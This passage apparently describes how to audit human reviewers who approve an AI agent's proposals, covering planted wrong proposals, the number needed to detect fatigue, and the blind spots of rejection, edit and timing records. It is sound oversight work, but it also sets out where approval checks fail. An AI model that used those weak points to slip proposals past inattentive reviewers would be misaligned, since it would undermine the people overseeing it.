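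Their most informative check is to plant harmless errors. The auditor occasionally inserts a proposal that is wrong in a way that matters, such as a payment to the wrong account, and intercepts it so that it has no effect if the reviewer approves it. A full audit could work like this:

1. Prepare wrong proposals that resemble real ones, and a matching sound version of each.
2. Insert them at random points in the working day.
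3. Stop every wrong proposal from taking effect, whatever the reviewer decides.
4. Record the decision, any edits and the time taken.
5. Compare results from early and late in each session.

The sound versions show how often reviewers reject correct proposals. Random timing matters because it separates fatigue from differences between people.

An auditor would need about 105 planted errors early in sessions and 105 late to detect a fall in the catch rate as large as the one among Anthropic's testers. With ten reviewers who each received one early and one late error per week, this would take 11 weeks. Planting errors more often would speed up the audit, but reviewers might begin to expect them and read more carefully than usual. The audit would then overstate how well they catch real mistakes, although the extra attention might be useful in itself.

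The other measures come from ordinary records, and each has a blind spot:

| Measure | Warning sign | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | Reviewers reject almost nothing | The agent is almost always right |
| Edit rate | Reviewers never change a proposal | The proposals need no changes, or the tool makes editing difficult |
| Time per decision | Many approvals are too fast for anyone to have read the request | The reviewer already knew the details |

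Rejection and edit rates that look good can also mislead. Reviewers who know their employer counts edits can make trivial ones, and users in the planning experiment sometimes made plans worse by editing them. An auditor should therefore check whether a sample of the rejections and edits was right.

The share of approvals made in less than a minimum reading time is more useful than the average decision time, because one approval left open over lunch can raise the average enough to hide dozens of instant ones. At 240 words a minute, for example, a 60-word request takes 15 seconds to read. If reviewers approve most such requests in two seconds, they are probably not reading them in full. A longer time doesn't prove that they are, since a reviewer may have been answering an email. Only the planted errors can show whether reading the requests helps reviewers catch mistakes.
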